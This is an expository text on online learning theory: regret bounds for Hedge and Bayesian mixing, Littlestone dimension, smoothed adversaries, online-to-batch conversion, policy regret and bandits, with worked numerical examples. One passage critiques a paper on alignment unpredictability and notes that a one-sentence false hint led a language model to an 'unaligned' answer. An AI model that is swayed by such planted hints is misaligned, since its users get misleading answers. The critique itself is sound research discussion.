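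For example, expert A forecasts an 80% chance of rain every day and expert B forecasts 40%. On day 1 the learner forecasts the average, 60%. It rains, so A's share of the weight rises to two thirds, and on day 2 the learner forecasts 67%. It rains again, so the learner has given this two-day sequence a probability of 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40, which is exactly the average of A's 0.64 and B's 0.16.

The same holds for any number of experts and rounds. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence is the average of the probabilities that the experts gave to it. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N times the largest, so the learner's probability is at least 1/N times that of the best expert. Taking −ln of both sides shows that

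Regret ≤ ln N.

For 100 experts this bound is 4.6, whether after ten rounds or ten million. The proof doesn't require any expert to be correct about how the weather works, although Bayesian statistics usually assumes that one is. The learner may also start with unequal weights, as a Bayesian does with a prior. Its regret against an expert with a share π of the initial weight is then at most ln(1/π), which is 0.7 for an expert that starts with half the weight and 13.8 for one that starts with a millionth.

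The coin-flip argument fails under log loss because an expert that guesses coin flips with certainty suffers an infinite loss the first time it is wrong, while a learner that forecasts 50% loses only 0.69 per round. Bubeck proves that for log loss, and any other loss ℓ for which e^(−ηℓ) is a concave function of the forecast, averaging the forecasts removes the η²/8 term from Hedge's proof and leaves a regret bound of (ln N)/η. Squared error meets this condition with η = 1/2 when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, which gives a bound of about 9.2 for 100 experts.

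Under log loss, Bayesian mixing permanently removes all weight from an expert that gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, however well the expert forecasts later. Halving has the same drawback, since it discards an expert after one mistake. Experts can avoid the problem under Bayesian mixing by never forecasting exactly 0 or 1.

### Adversaries that react

Hedge's regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses each round's losses in response to everything the learner has done so far. The proof applies Hoeffding's lemma to each round separately, once the learner has set its probabilities, and the lemma holds for any losses that follow. Freund and Schapire even let the adversary see the current probabilities before it chooses the losses.

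As before, the adversary must not see the learner's current random draw before setting the losses. If it could, it would give the drawn expert a loss of 1 and all the others 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would lose every time and the best of 100 experts would lose at most 100 times, so regret would be at least 9,900.

In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can react to the learner's earlier moves. Freund and Schapire count a defeat as 1 and a tie as 1/2. If the three experts are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", their losses average 1/2 in every round whatever the opponent plays, so the best of them loses at most 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Hedge's regret is at most 74, so its expected loss is at most 5,074, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and remembers every move. If the opponent ends up playing rock in half of the rounds and paper and scissors in a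 quarter each, "always paper" loses 3,750, and Hedge's expected loss is at most 3,824.

These figures are expectations, and an unlucky series of draws can make the actual loss higher. Bubeck adds a term to account for this, so that regret is at most √(T ln N / 2) + √(T ln(1/δ) / 2) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, regret is below about 303 with at least 99% probability.

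The figure of 3,750 for "always paper" assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves, but an opponent facing paper every time would soon have switched to scissors. Losses that depend on the learner's past actions need a different kind of guarantee.

### What the learner needs from its experts

Hedge has to see the loss of every expert, including those it did not follow. But a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how the others would have worked. In such cases the learner can estimate the losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it took, so that a loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.1 counts as 10, and it records 0 for every other action. These estimates are right on average but noisy. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, using them multiplies the regret bound by √K for K actions, so the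 bound for 100 treatments is ten times as high. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, settled the case in which N experts each recommend one of K actions and the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. The lowest regret it can guarantee is of order √(TK ln(N/K)).

The losses must also have a known limit. If the loss in one round can reach 1,000 instead of 1, the bound of 152 becomes 152,000. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) relaxes this requirement by limiting a moment of the losses (the average of the loss raised to some power) instead of their size, so very large losses can occur but must be rare.

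Hedge's guarantee is useful only if at least one expert is good. If the best of 100 experts errs in 40% of 10,000 rounds, the bound for the learner is 4,152 mistakes, an error rate of 41.5%. If all 100 experts overlook the same danger, the learner will probably overlook it too. The bound also compares the learner with a single expert followed throughout, so it doesn't ensure that the learner will switch in time when a different expert becomes the best.

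The obvious remedy is to consult more experts, which raises the bound only slightly. Going from 100 to 200 experts raises it from 152 to 163, and the new experts may include a much better one. Bubeck suggests using different statistical methods as the experts, so that the learner does almost as well as the best method even if an adversary picks the data. But the work per round grows in proportion to N, and for an infinite class of rules ln N is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

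## Which families of rules can be learned against an adversary?

Hedge keeps a weight for every rule, so it cannot run on an infinite class. The Standard Optimal Algorithm can, but a single wrong label may make it permanently discard the best rule. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) combined the two algorithms by replacing the infinite class with a finite set of experts and running Hedge on that set.

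### A finite team for an infinite class

Suppose a bank wants to flag payments from one fraudulent account, which could have any name. Each rule flags a different account, so the class is infinite, but its Littlestone dimension d is only 1. The labels come from customers' reports, some of which are wrong, so there may be no rule that fits them all.

If the Standard Optimal Algorithm received the best rule's answers instead of the real labels, it would make at most d mistakes. A learner that knew when those mistakes would happen could reverse the algorithm's prediction in just those rounds and copy the best rule perfectly. It doesn't know, so it creates one expert for every possible list of at most d rounds. Each expert does the following:

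1. It runs its own copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm.
2. In the rounds on its list, it gives the opposite of the algorithm's prediction. In all other rounds, it gives the prediction itself.
3. It feeds its own answer back to the algorithm as if that were the true label, and ignores the real one.

At the bank, the algorithm clears every payment until it is corrected. Suppose the best rule flags account Q, whose first payment arrives in round 5. The expert whose list contains only round 5 clears the first four payments and flags only Q from round 5 on. It agrees with the best rule in every round, however many reports are wrong. Over 10,000 rounds there are 10,001 experts, one for each round and one with an empty list, so Hedge's regret is at most 215.

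For dimension d, the team has at most (eT/d)ᵈ experts, so Hedge's regret is at most √(½ d T ln(eT/d)). If a rule may flag up to three accounts, d is 3 and the team has 167 billion experts. Regret is still at most 359, or 0.036 per round, because the bound depends on the team's size only through its logarithm.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied a milder adversary, which labels the inputs with a rule from the class, but each label is wrong with a probability of at most 25%. In the three-account example, about 2,500 of the 10,000 labels may be wrong, yet the learner disagrees with the true rule at most 193 times on average.

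### Where the boundary lies

An adversary can also force regret by dividing the T rounds into d equal blocks and walking down a mistake tree of depth d. In each block it repeats the input at the current node and flips a coin for every label, then follows the branch of the more common label. Any learner errs in half of the rounds on average, while some rule in the class gives the more common label in every block. The learner's regret is therefore at least √(dT/8), or about 61 with three accounts.

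These two bounds differ by a factor that grows like √(ln T). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues removed this factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) by proving that the optimal regret is of order √(dT). Their proof uses experts that copy a rule only approximately, because it takes far fewer experts to match every rule in 99% of rounds than in all of them. The proof combines approximations at many levels of accuracy.

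If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the adversary can use a tree of depth T and present each input once. The learner errs in half of the rounds on average, while one rule fits all the labels, so expected regret is at least T/2. Sublinear regret is therefore possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This is also the condition for a finite mistake bound in the realizable case, so dropping the assumption of a perfect rule doesn't change which classes are learnable.

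According to *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026), whether a class has finite Littlestone dimension also determines whether it can be learned under differential privacy, which limits how much the result reveals about any one person's data. Alon and colleagues found that a sample of fixed size can accurately represent a stream of data that reacts to the sampling only if the dimension is finite. For example, a navigation app creates such a stream when it estimates traffic from a sample of drivers and then sends them down other roads, which changes the traffic.

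The condition excludes thresholds with real-valued cut-offs, because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible cut-offs forever. It therefore also excludes intervals and linear rules. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) observe in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* that the dimension is typically infinite for natural classes.

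In practice, limited precision makes the dimension finite. A cut-off stored in 64 bits can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, so the dimension is at most 64 and Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 471. A margin also limits the dimension, to at most 100 for linear rules with a margin of 0.1. For these rules, the regret bound of Ben-David and colleagues after a million rounds is about 26,000, or 0.026 per round. But they count a comparator's correct answer as a mistake if it falls inside the margin, which makes the comparison easier for the learner.

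### Smoothed adversaries

Bisection requires the adversary to choose each input exactly. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) removes that ability. In each round, its smoothed adversary chooses a distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. A number σ between 0 and 1 limits how concentrated the distribution may be, so a region that contains a share p of all possible inputs may receive a probability of at most p/σ. The adversary may still react to everything that has happened, and it still controls the labels.

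For example, a thermometer whose random error spreads evenly over 1% of its range has a σ of 0.01. Suppose an adversary has narrowed the unknown cut-off to an interval one millionth of the range wide. The next reading has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling inside that interval, so bisection nearly stops.

The learner can now run Hedge on a million evenly spaced cut-offs, with regret of at most 263 against the best of them over 10,000 rounds. The best real-valued cut-off lies between two of these, and its predictions differ from theirs only on inputs that fall into that gap. Haghtalab and colleagues show that even an adaptive adversary is unlikely to steer many inputs into one gap. They treat each input as if the adversary had picked it from a batch of uniform random draws, whose size is about 1/σ times a logarithmic factor. The real inputs are then part of a larger collection of independent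 draws, and it is unlikely that any gap contains more than a few dozen of those draws.

The same argument works for any class of finite VC dimension d and gives regret of order √(dT ln(T/(dσ))). This figure grows slowly as σ shrinks. For thresholds over 10,000 rounds, lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by about 15%.

Smoothness is plausible for physical readings because they contain measurement error, but less so for text, where a spammer chooses the exact words. One can still treat every possible message as an input and set σ to one divided by the number of messages. There are about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the bound depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 216. The bound therefore remains useful if the learner knows the range of possible messages.

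Some assumption of this type is unavoidable. Blanchard and colleagues replace p/σ with any function of p that tends to zero as p does, and prove that such a limit is necessary and sufficient for learning every class of finite VC dimension. Without it, the adversary can choose from infinitely many separate regions, hitting each with at least some fixed probability, and it can put these regions in order and bisect the sequence. An endless series of new types of fraud would break the condition if each type made up at least 5% of payments at some point.

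*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) shows that for linear rules, a single learner succeeds under every restriction on the adversary that makes learning possible, without being told which one applies.

### The price in computing time

Nobody can run 167 billion experts that each compute Littlestone dimensions in every round. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, list the known obstacles: approximating the dimension to within a constant factor is intractable even for finite classes, and no program can carry out the Standard Optimal Algorithm for some infinite classes.

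Researchers therefore study learners that can access the class only through an oracle, a subroutine for some simpler task. An optimisation oracle returns the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which is roughly what ordinary training does. A consistency oracle only reports whether any rule fits a dataset perfectly.

Many experts in the team eventually give a sequence of answers that no rule in the class could produce. Attias and colleagues use a consistency oracle to find and drop these experts. If the VC dimension is 1, at most t + 1 sequences of answers are possible on t inputs, so the total number of queries over T rounds grows like T², or about 100 million for 10,000 rounds. For a VC dimension of v, it grows like T to the power v + 1. In earlier methods, the exponent of T was exponential in the Littlestone dimension.

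The worst-case regret of oracle-based learners grows exponentially with the Littlestone dimension. Making fewer queries can increase it further. Attias and colleagues prove that a learner that makes Q queries in T rounds, where Q is much smaller than √T, has regret of at least the order of T/Q on some classes of dimension 1. With 100 queries in a million rounds, the regret is at least on the order of 10,000 mistakes.

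Smoothed adversaries make computation easier too. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that calls an optimisation oracle once per round and doesn't need to know σ, T or the reference distribution that defines smoothness. It adds random noise to the score of each past example before it optimises, because choosing the best rule so far is not enough. The majority learner did that and lost every round of alternating weather. After 10,000 days of such weather, the counts of the two outcomes differ by at most one, while the total noise is typically about 100, so the new learner's forecast is close to a coin flip.

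Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the settings for thresholds with T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, without constants or hidden logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | √(dT) | 100 |
| Smoothed, known reference distribution | √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) | 372 |
| Smoothed, unknown reference distribution, one oracle call per round | d√(T/σ) | 1,000 |
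| Unrestricted | T/2 | 5,000 |

Not knowing the reference distribution is expensive when σ is tiny. For the 20-token messages, 1/σ is 10⁹⁴, and the third bound is useless.

### Does hardness make aligned models unpredictable?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply the hardness result to language models. They treat a model that answers a forbidden request as an online learner, and the safe responses as its class of rules. The best possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of that class. Since no fast algorithm can approximate this dimension in general, they conclude that users may be unable to predict how many mistakes the model will make. They argue that it is good for safety that attackers face the same difficulty, and call this "safety symmetry".

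Both parts of the argument are weak. The hardness result means that no fast algorithm works for every class, but it doesn't establish that the safe responses of a real model form a hard one. A developer can also estimate how often a model fails by testing it, without computing any dimension. Attackers don't need to know a mistake bound, only a prompt that works. In one of Spelda and Stritecky's own demonstrations, a one-sentence false hint made a model give an answer that they judged "unaligned". All their demonstrations are single prompts about one research paper, so they provide little evidence about alignment in general.

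### More labels, and generating text

Predicting a word or a diagnosis involves more than two labels, so knowing that a prediction is wrong doesn't reveal the right label. The experts for this case therefore look at the real labels in the rounds on their lists, and one of them makes at most d more mistakes than the best rule. The trees that define d still have two branches at each node, but the branches can carry any two different labels. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, prove that the optimal regret is again of order √(dT), even with infinitely many labels.

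*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) studies a learner that has to produce valid strings from an unknown language. In each round it outputs a string and then sees a valid one, but it never finds out whether its own output was valid. If the class of possible languages has Littlestone dimension d, the learner can keep the number of invalid outputs over T rounds to the order of d log(1 + T/d). This bound grows with T, unlike the mistake bound for prediction, because the learner gets no corrections.

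The dimension matters here too. Suppose each possible language leaves out some finite set of strings. A learner can eventually stop producing invalid strings, but for any T there is a language that leaves out all of the learner's first T outputs.

### Large neural networks

A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings. If it answers yes/no questions, its Littlestone dimension is therefore at most 16 billion, and could be much lower. Even if Hedge could be run over all these settings, it would need about 55 trillion rounds before its regret bound fell to 0.01 per round, so the general theory gives no useful bound here. A trained network may still make few mistakes, because the dimension describes the worst sequence for the whole class.

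Bounds for networks with more structure can be much smaller, but they are very sensitive to the margin. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* considers networks in which every neuron in every layer separates its inputs by a margin γ. For L layers, the mistake bound is about (1/γ)^(4L + 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. With three layers, the bound is about 16,000 mistakes for a margin of 0.5 and 100 trillion for a margin of 0.1.

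Language models produce one token at a time. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that a long chain of reasoning need not multiply the difficulty of learning to predict the result. The learner predicts the last token that an unknown generator produces after M steps. If it sees only the correct last token after each prediction, its mistake bound grows at most logarithmically with M. If it sees the whole chain, the bound is d, the dimension of the class of single-step generators, whatever the length of the chain. This is because the learner can find the first token where its own chain went wrong, and correcting that token lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least 1. The value of d for a real language model is unknown.

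A learner can still get Hedge's regret bound with networks of any size by treating a few already trained networks as experts. But the bound then limits regret only against those networks, not against the other rules that the same architecture could have learned.

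## What does a regret bound say about a model trained once and frozen?

In every bound so far, the learner sees the right answer after each prediction and can adjust the next one. Developers of deployed models often train on a fixed dataset and then freeze the model, so that later mistakes no longer change it. If the data are i.i.d., a regret bound still limits the frozen model's error, through a method called online-to-batch conversion:

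1. Arrange T i.i.d. examples in a stream and run an online learner through it once.
2. Save the predictor that the learner uses in each round, h₁ to h_T.
3. Output the average of these predictors, or one of them chosen at random.

### Why the conversion works

Let the risk R(h) of a predictor h be its expected loss on a new example, and let h* be the comparator with the lowest risk. The learner builds hₜ from only the first t − 1 examples, so example t is as new to hₜ as any future example. The learner's expected loss in round t therefore equals the expected risk of hₜ.

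Over all T rounds, h* has an expected total loss of T · R(h*). The best comparator in hindsight does at least as well on the actual stream, so the learner's expected total loss is at most T · R(h*) plus its expected regret. Dividing by T gives

average of E[R(hₜ)] ≤ R(h*) + E[Regret]/T.

The left side equals the expected risk of a predictor chosen at random from the run. For convex losses, such as squared error, the average of those predictors does at least as well, because the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses.

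With 100 experts and 10,000 examples, Hedge's regret is at most 152. The frozen model averages Hedge's probabilities over the rounds and draws an expert from the result. If the best expert errs on 20% of new cases, this model errs on at most 21.5% in expectation. In the realizable case, regret equals the number of mistakes. A perceptron with a margin of 0.1 makes at most 100 mistakes, so after 10,000 examples the expected error rate of the frozen predictor is at most 1%.

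The guarantee doesn't cover the last predictor, the one most people would deploy. A learner that predicts nonsense in the final round adds at most 1 to its regret, but if that round's predictor were frozen, every later prediction would be nonsense too. Uniform averaging, on the other hand, gives the poor predictors from early in the run as much weight as the later ones. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) instead uses the data to choose the weights, which helps most when the predictors differ widely in risk.

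Orabona calls it a misconception that a learner designed for adversaries must waste data when there is no adversary, and shows that converting a standard online method gives an excess risk of order 1/√T for convex losses of limited steepness, which is optimal. There are exceptions. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) compares the best rates for estimating functions under squared error. For rough functions of four variables (smoothness 1), the best regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), while the best i.i.d. risk shrinks like T^(−1/3). After a million examples, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

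### A guarantee for one training run

The bound above holds on average over possible training sets, but a developer has only one. In *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004) proved a version that holds with high probability. Earlier, Littlestone had tested every predictor from the run on separate validation data, and Helmbold and Warmuth had bounded the expected risk of one chosen at random from them.

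The proof looks at the difference between the risk of hₜ and its actual loss in round t. Given the past, this difference is zero on average. A sequence with that property is a martingale difference sequence, and it behaves like the winnings from fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results. The Hoeffding-Azuma inequality limits how far the sum of such terms can drift from zero. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

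average of R(hₜ) ≤ (learner's total loss)/T + √(2 ln(1/δ)/T).

This is useful even without a regret bound, because the learner's loss is known at the end of the run. If that loss averages 0.23 over 10,000 examples, the averaged predictor has a risk of at most 0.255 with 95% confidence, no matter how large the class is.

To compare the learner with h*, one applies the inequality a second time, treating h* as a learner that never changes its predictor. Allowing each application a failure probability of δ/2 gives

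average of R(hₜ) ≤ R(h*) + Regret/T + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T).

For 100 experts, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the regret term is 0.015 and the deviation term is 0.054, so the frozen model's risk exceeds the best expert's by at most 0.07. Most of this is the deviation term, which allows for an unlucky sample and doesn't depend on the number of experts. Since each loss lies in an interval of width 1, a sharper form of the same inequality halves the deviation term and lowers the total to 0.042.

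If the loss isn't convex, the averaged predictor may be worse than the predictors it combines. For this case, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each predictor by its loss on the rest of the stream, which it has not seen, plus a penalty that grows as less data remains. With high probability, the predictor with the lowest score is nearly as good as the predictors in the run are on average.

### Why the converse fails

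A good i.i.d. learner can't in general be turned into a good online learner. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" above some unknown threshold, and a learner picks any cut-off between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in 10,000 i.i.d. examples. It can misclassify the next input only if that input falls between those two, which would make it the highest "no" or the lowest "yes" of all 10,001 inputs. Each input is equally likely to hold those positions, so the probability of a mistake is at most 2/10,001, or about 0.02%. An adversary can place every input in the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far, and force a mistake every time.

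Every class that is learnable online is also learnable from i.i.d. data, because its VC dimension never exceeds its Littlestone dimension. Some classes are learnable from i.i.d. data but not online, such as thresholds with real-valued cut-offs, which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Models trained by other methods

Classical conversion applies only to predictors from an online run, and low regret against every comparator may be impossible or require too much computation. In *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, Lugosi and Neu (2023) show how to use regret bounds to bound the generalisation error of a model trained by any method. This error is the gap between the model's risk and its average loss on the training data.

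Their proof uses an imaginary game on the training set. In each round, an online learner picks a probability distribution over models before it sees the next example. Each model's cost is its loss on that example minus its risk. The learner can't do better or worse than zero on average, because the example is new to it. Now take the trained model as the comparator. Its average cost over the game is its training loss minus its risk, which is the generalisation error with a minus sign. It follows that

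generalisation error = Regret/T − (learner's average cost).

The last term is a martingale average close to zero, so a regret bound for this game also bounds generalisation error. The proof only requires that an online learner exists, so nobody has to run it.

Lugosi and Neu recover a classical "PAC-Bayesian" bound by using exponential weights as the imaginary learner. The bound depends on how much weight the learner initially gave to the trained model. Suppose that, before training, a developer fixes a code for describing models, and the trained model's description is 1,000 bits long. Its initial weight can then be 2^(−1000), and after a million examples its generalisation error is below 0.04 with 95% confidence. For a network that needs 16 billion bits, the same formula gives a bound of about 149, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative for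 a large network only if the network has a much shorter description or some other special structure.

### How many examples multicalibration needs

Online-to-batch conversion also helped settle how much data a forecaster needs for multicalibration, which requires its probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups. Plain calibration to within error ε needs on the order of ε⁻² i.i.d. examples, because a forecaster can predict the overall base rate every time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration needs on the order of ε⁻³, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

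The upper bound comes from an online algorithm that uses K different forecast values. Its error per round over T rounds is about 1/K + √(K/T), where the first term comes from rounding and the second from chance. Averaging its forecasting rules into one frozen, randomised forecaster adds another term of order √(K/T). Setting K to about T^(1/3) makes every term about T^(−1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples.

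The lower bound uses true probabilities that form a staircase of about 1/ε steps, whose details encode a hidden message of about 1/ε bits. The groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated forecaster must be accurate enough to reveal the whole message. Each example provides at most about ε² bits of information about the message, so about ε⁻³ examples are necessary. With a fixed number of groups, the number of examples needed falls back to ε⁻², because the forecaster can estimate a separate base rate for each combination of group memberships.

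The best online error for multicalibration also shrinks like T^(−1/3), so i.i.d. data don't improve the rate at all. For plain calibration they do.

### What remains without i.i.d. data

The martingale argument survives if the data follow any process whatsoever. Let Rₜ(h) be the expected loss of h in round t, given everything that happened before. The predictor hₜ is already fixed at that point, so its loss minus Rₜ(hₜ) is still zero on average. For any comparator h chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

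average of Rₜ(hₜ) ≤ average of Rₜ(h) + Regret/T + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T).

With the same numbers as before, the gap is again at most 0.07. But this bound concerns each predictor in its own round, along the sequence of data that actually occurred. If the data are i.i.d., Rₜ is the same function in every round, including future ones. Otherwise, the risk of h₁₀ on day 10 may be unrelated to its risk next year.

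*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives an example that can be retold with weather. Each day's weather copies the previous day's with a probability of 90%, and otherwise a fair coin decides. A learner that always forecasts yesterday's weather errs on 5% of days. Over 10,000 days it makes roughly 4,300 fewer mistakes than the better of "always rain" and "always dry", so its regret is about −4,300. The learner does well only because it keeps updating. Its predictor on any given day is one of those two constant rules, and freezing it gives an error rate of 50% on distant days. The i.i.d. formula, which doesn't apply to dependent data like this, would give about 7%.

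Agarwal and Duchi restore the guarantee by adding two conditions. The process must be "mixing", meaning that the past gradually loses its influence on the future, and the learner must change its predictor only slightly from round to round. In a stream of 10,000 days where one day's influence fades after about 50 days, the deviation term is roughly what 200 independent examples would give. The weather process is mixing, but the learner that copies yesterday's weather changes its predictor too abruptly to meet the second condition.

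Mixing processes still settle into one long-run distribution. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) allows the distribution to keep changing. It measures the change between two days by their discrepancy, the largest difference in expected loss between those days for any rule in the class. Its bound is the i.i.d. bound plus twice the average discrepancy between the training days and tomorrow. The table shows the resulting limit on how far the frozen model's risk tomorrow can exceed the best expert's, for 100 experts, 95% confidence and one example a day.

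| Discrepancy between consecutive days | Trained on the last 10,000 days | Trained on the last 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| At most 0.00001 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| At most 0.0001 | 1.07 | 0.32 |

With faster drift, old data do more harm than good. The bound also gets worse the longer the model stays frozen. In the last row, each further day adds 0.0002, so after 1,000 days the figure for the shorter training period rises from 0.32 to 0.52. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) proves bounds for processes that are neither stationary nor mixing, and estimates the discrepancy from data. That estimate needs its own assumptions because future data aren't available.

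### The world changes the day after

Suppose a spam filter sees one message a day, and for 10,000 days a message is spam exactly when it contains a link. The class contains this rule and its reverse. Hedge makes about 29 mistakes in expectation over those days, and a filter frozen at the average of Hedge's predictors follows the correct rule 99.7% of the time. On day 10,001, spammers stop using links and legitimate senders start. The frozen filter is now wrong on 99.7% of days, although the regret in training was small.

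A better training method would not have helped. The training data would have been identical if nothing had changed on day 10,001, so any method would have produced the same filter in both cases, or the same distribution over filters if it randomised. The correct answers after the freeze are opposite in the two cases, so the filter's error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one case it errs at least half of the time.

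If Hedge keeps running until day 100,000, its regret bound still applies. The best comparator is then the reverse rule, which makes 10,000 mistakes, so Hedge makes at most about 10,190 in expectation, compared with almost 90,000 for the frozen filter. Hedge recovers slowly because by day 10,000 it gives the reverse rule almost no weight, and it needs about another 10,000 days to restore that weight. Faster recovery requires an algorithm with a regret bound against comparators that may change over time.

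A regret bound holds for any sequence of data if the system keeps learning from correct feedback. Applying it to a frozen model requires a further assumption about future data, such as that they are i.i.d., mixing or slowly drifting. Regular retraining can replace part of that assumption, but only if someone keeps supplying the right answers after deployment.

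## What if the environment reacts to the learner?

A system that keeps learning from correct feedback can have low regret and still do badly if its actions change what happens next. This is because regret is calculated by evaluating every comparator on the sequence that the system's actions produced.

Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Each loses 0.4 if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 1. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, two simple learners do as follows:

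| Learner | Total loss | Regret | Loss beyond that of the best constant action played from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 799.2 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Always cooperates | 400 | 400 | 0 |

When the learner always defects, tit-for-tat defects from round 2 on. Against those moves, cooperating would have been worse in every round, so the learner's regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have lost about half as much. The cooperative learner has a regret of 400 because "always defect" would have lost nothing against an opponent that kept cooperating, even though tit-for-tat would have responded by defecting.

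Low regret even requires the learner to defect in most rounds. Whatever the opponent does, the loss from defecting is at least 0.2 lower than the loss from cooperating, so every cooperative move adds at least 0.2 to the regret against "always defect". Hedge's regret over these 1,000 rounds is at most 18.6, so it cooperates at most 93 times on average. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players who both minimise regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each.

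### Policy regret

A learner can also keep its regret low by raising the comparators' measured losses. Arora and colleagues imagine an action that is always followed by a round in which every option has a loss of 1. A learner that repeats this action has almost no regret, because every comparator does just as badly on the resulting sequence.

They therefore define policy regret, which lets the adversary react to the comparator. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁ to X_T be the learner's actions. Then

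Policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The second term is the total loss of a player who takes action y in every round. The last column of the table shows policy regret, which equals ordinary regret against an oblivious adversary.

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the learner plays action y in round 1 with probability p > 0. The adversary sets all losses to 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, it sets all losses to 1 if the learner began with y, and to 0 otherwise. The learner has no information about this rule before round 1, and its later actions don't affect its loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round. But the learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing any other action would have lost nothing. If the learner chooses between two actions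 by coin flip in round 1, its expected policy regret after 10,000 rounds is about 5,000.

Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary eventually forgets the learner's past actions. The learner then has to take each action to find out how the adversary reacts to it.

### Learning from the chosen action's loss

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a player learns a machine's payout only by playing it. The learner must therefore sometimes try actions that look bad, which is unnecessary with full feedback because it sees how those actions would have done anyway. If a doctor abandons a treatment after a few early failures, an adversary can make that treatment perfect from then on without the doctor ever finding out.

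The standard algorithm is EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". It runs Hedge with learning rate η on the estimated losses described earlier. The estimate for the action the learner took is ℓ/p, where ℓ is the action's loss and p is the probability with which the learner chose it, and the estimate for every other action is 0.

Suppose the learner chooses an action with probability 0.2, and the action's loss is 0.5. The estimated loss is 2.5 when the learner chooses that action and 0 otherwise, so it averages to the correct 0.5.

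The drawback of this method is variance. In the regret proof, each round adds η/2 times the average squared estimate, weighted by the actions' probabilities. For one action, the expected squared estimate is p × (ℓ/p)² = ℓ²/p, and weighting it by p leaves ℓ², which is at most 1. With K actions the sum is at most K, so

Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The best learning rate gives the bound √(2TK ln K), which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) also states. For 10 treatments and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 679, or 0.068 per patient. Orabona shows that setting the probabilities differently removes the logarithm, which leaves the optimal order of √(TK).

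EXP3 has no separate exploration step, because every action always keeps some weight. It estimates an action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of taking that action, so an action with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 1 gets an estimate of 100 when the learner takes it. According to *Explore no more* (2015), these jumps are too large for a bound that holds with high probability, so EXP3's guarantee holds only on average. Adding a small constant to the probability before dividing solves the problem but makes the estimates slightly too low.

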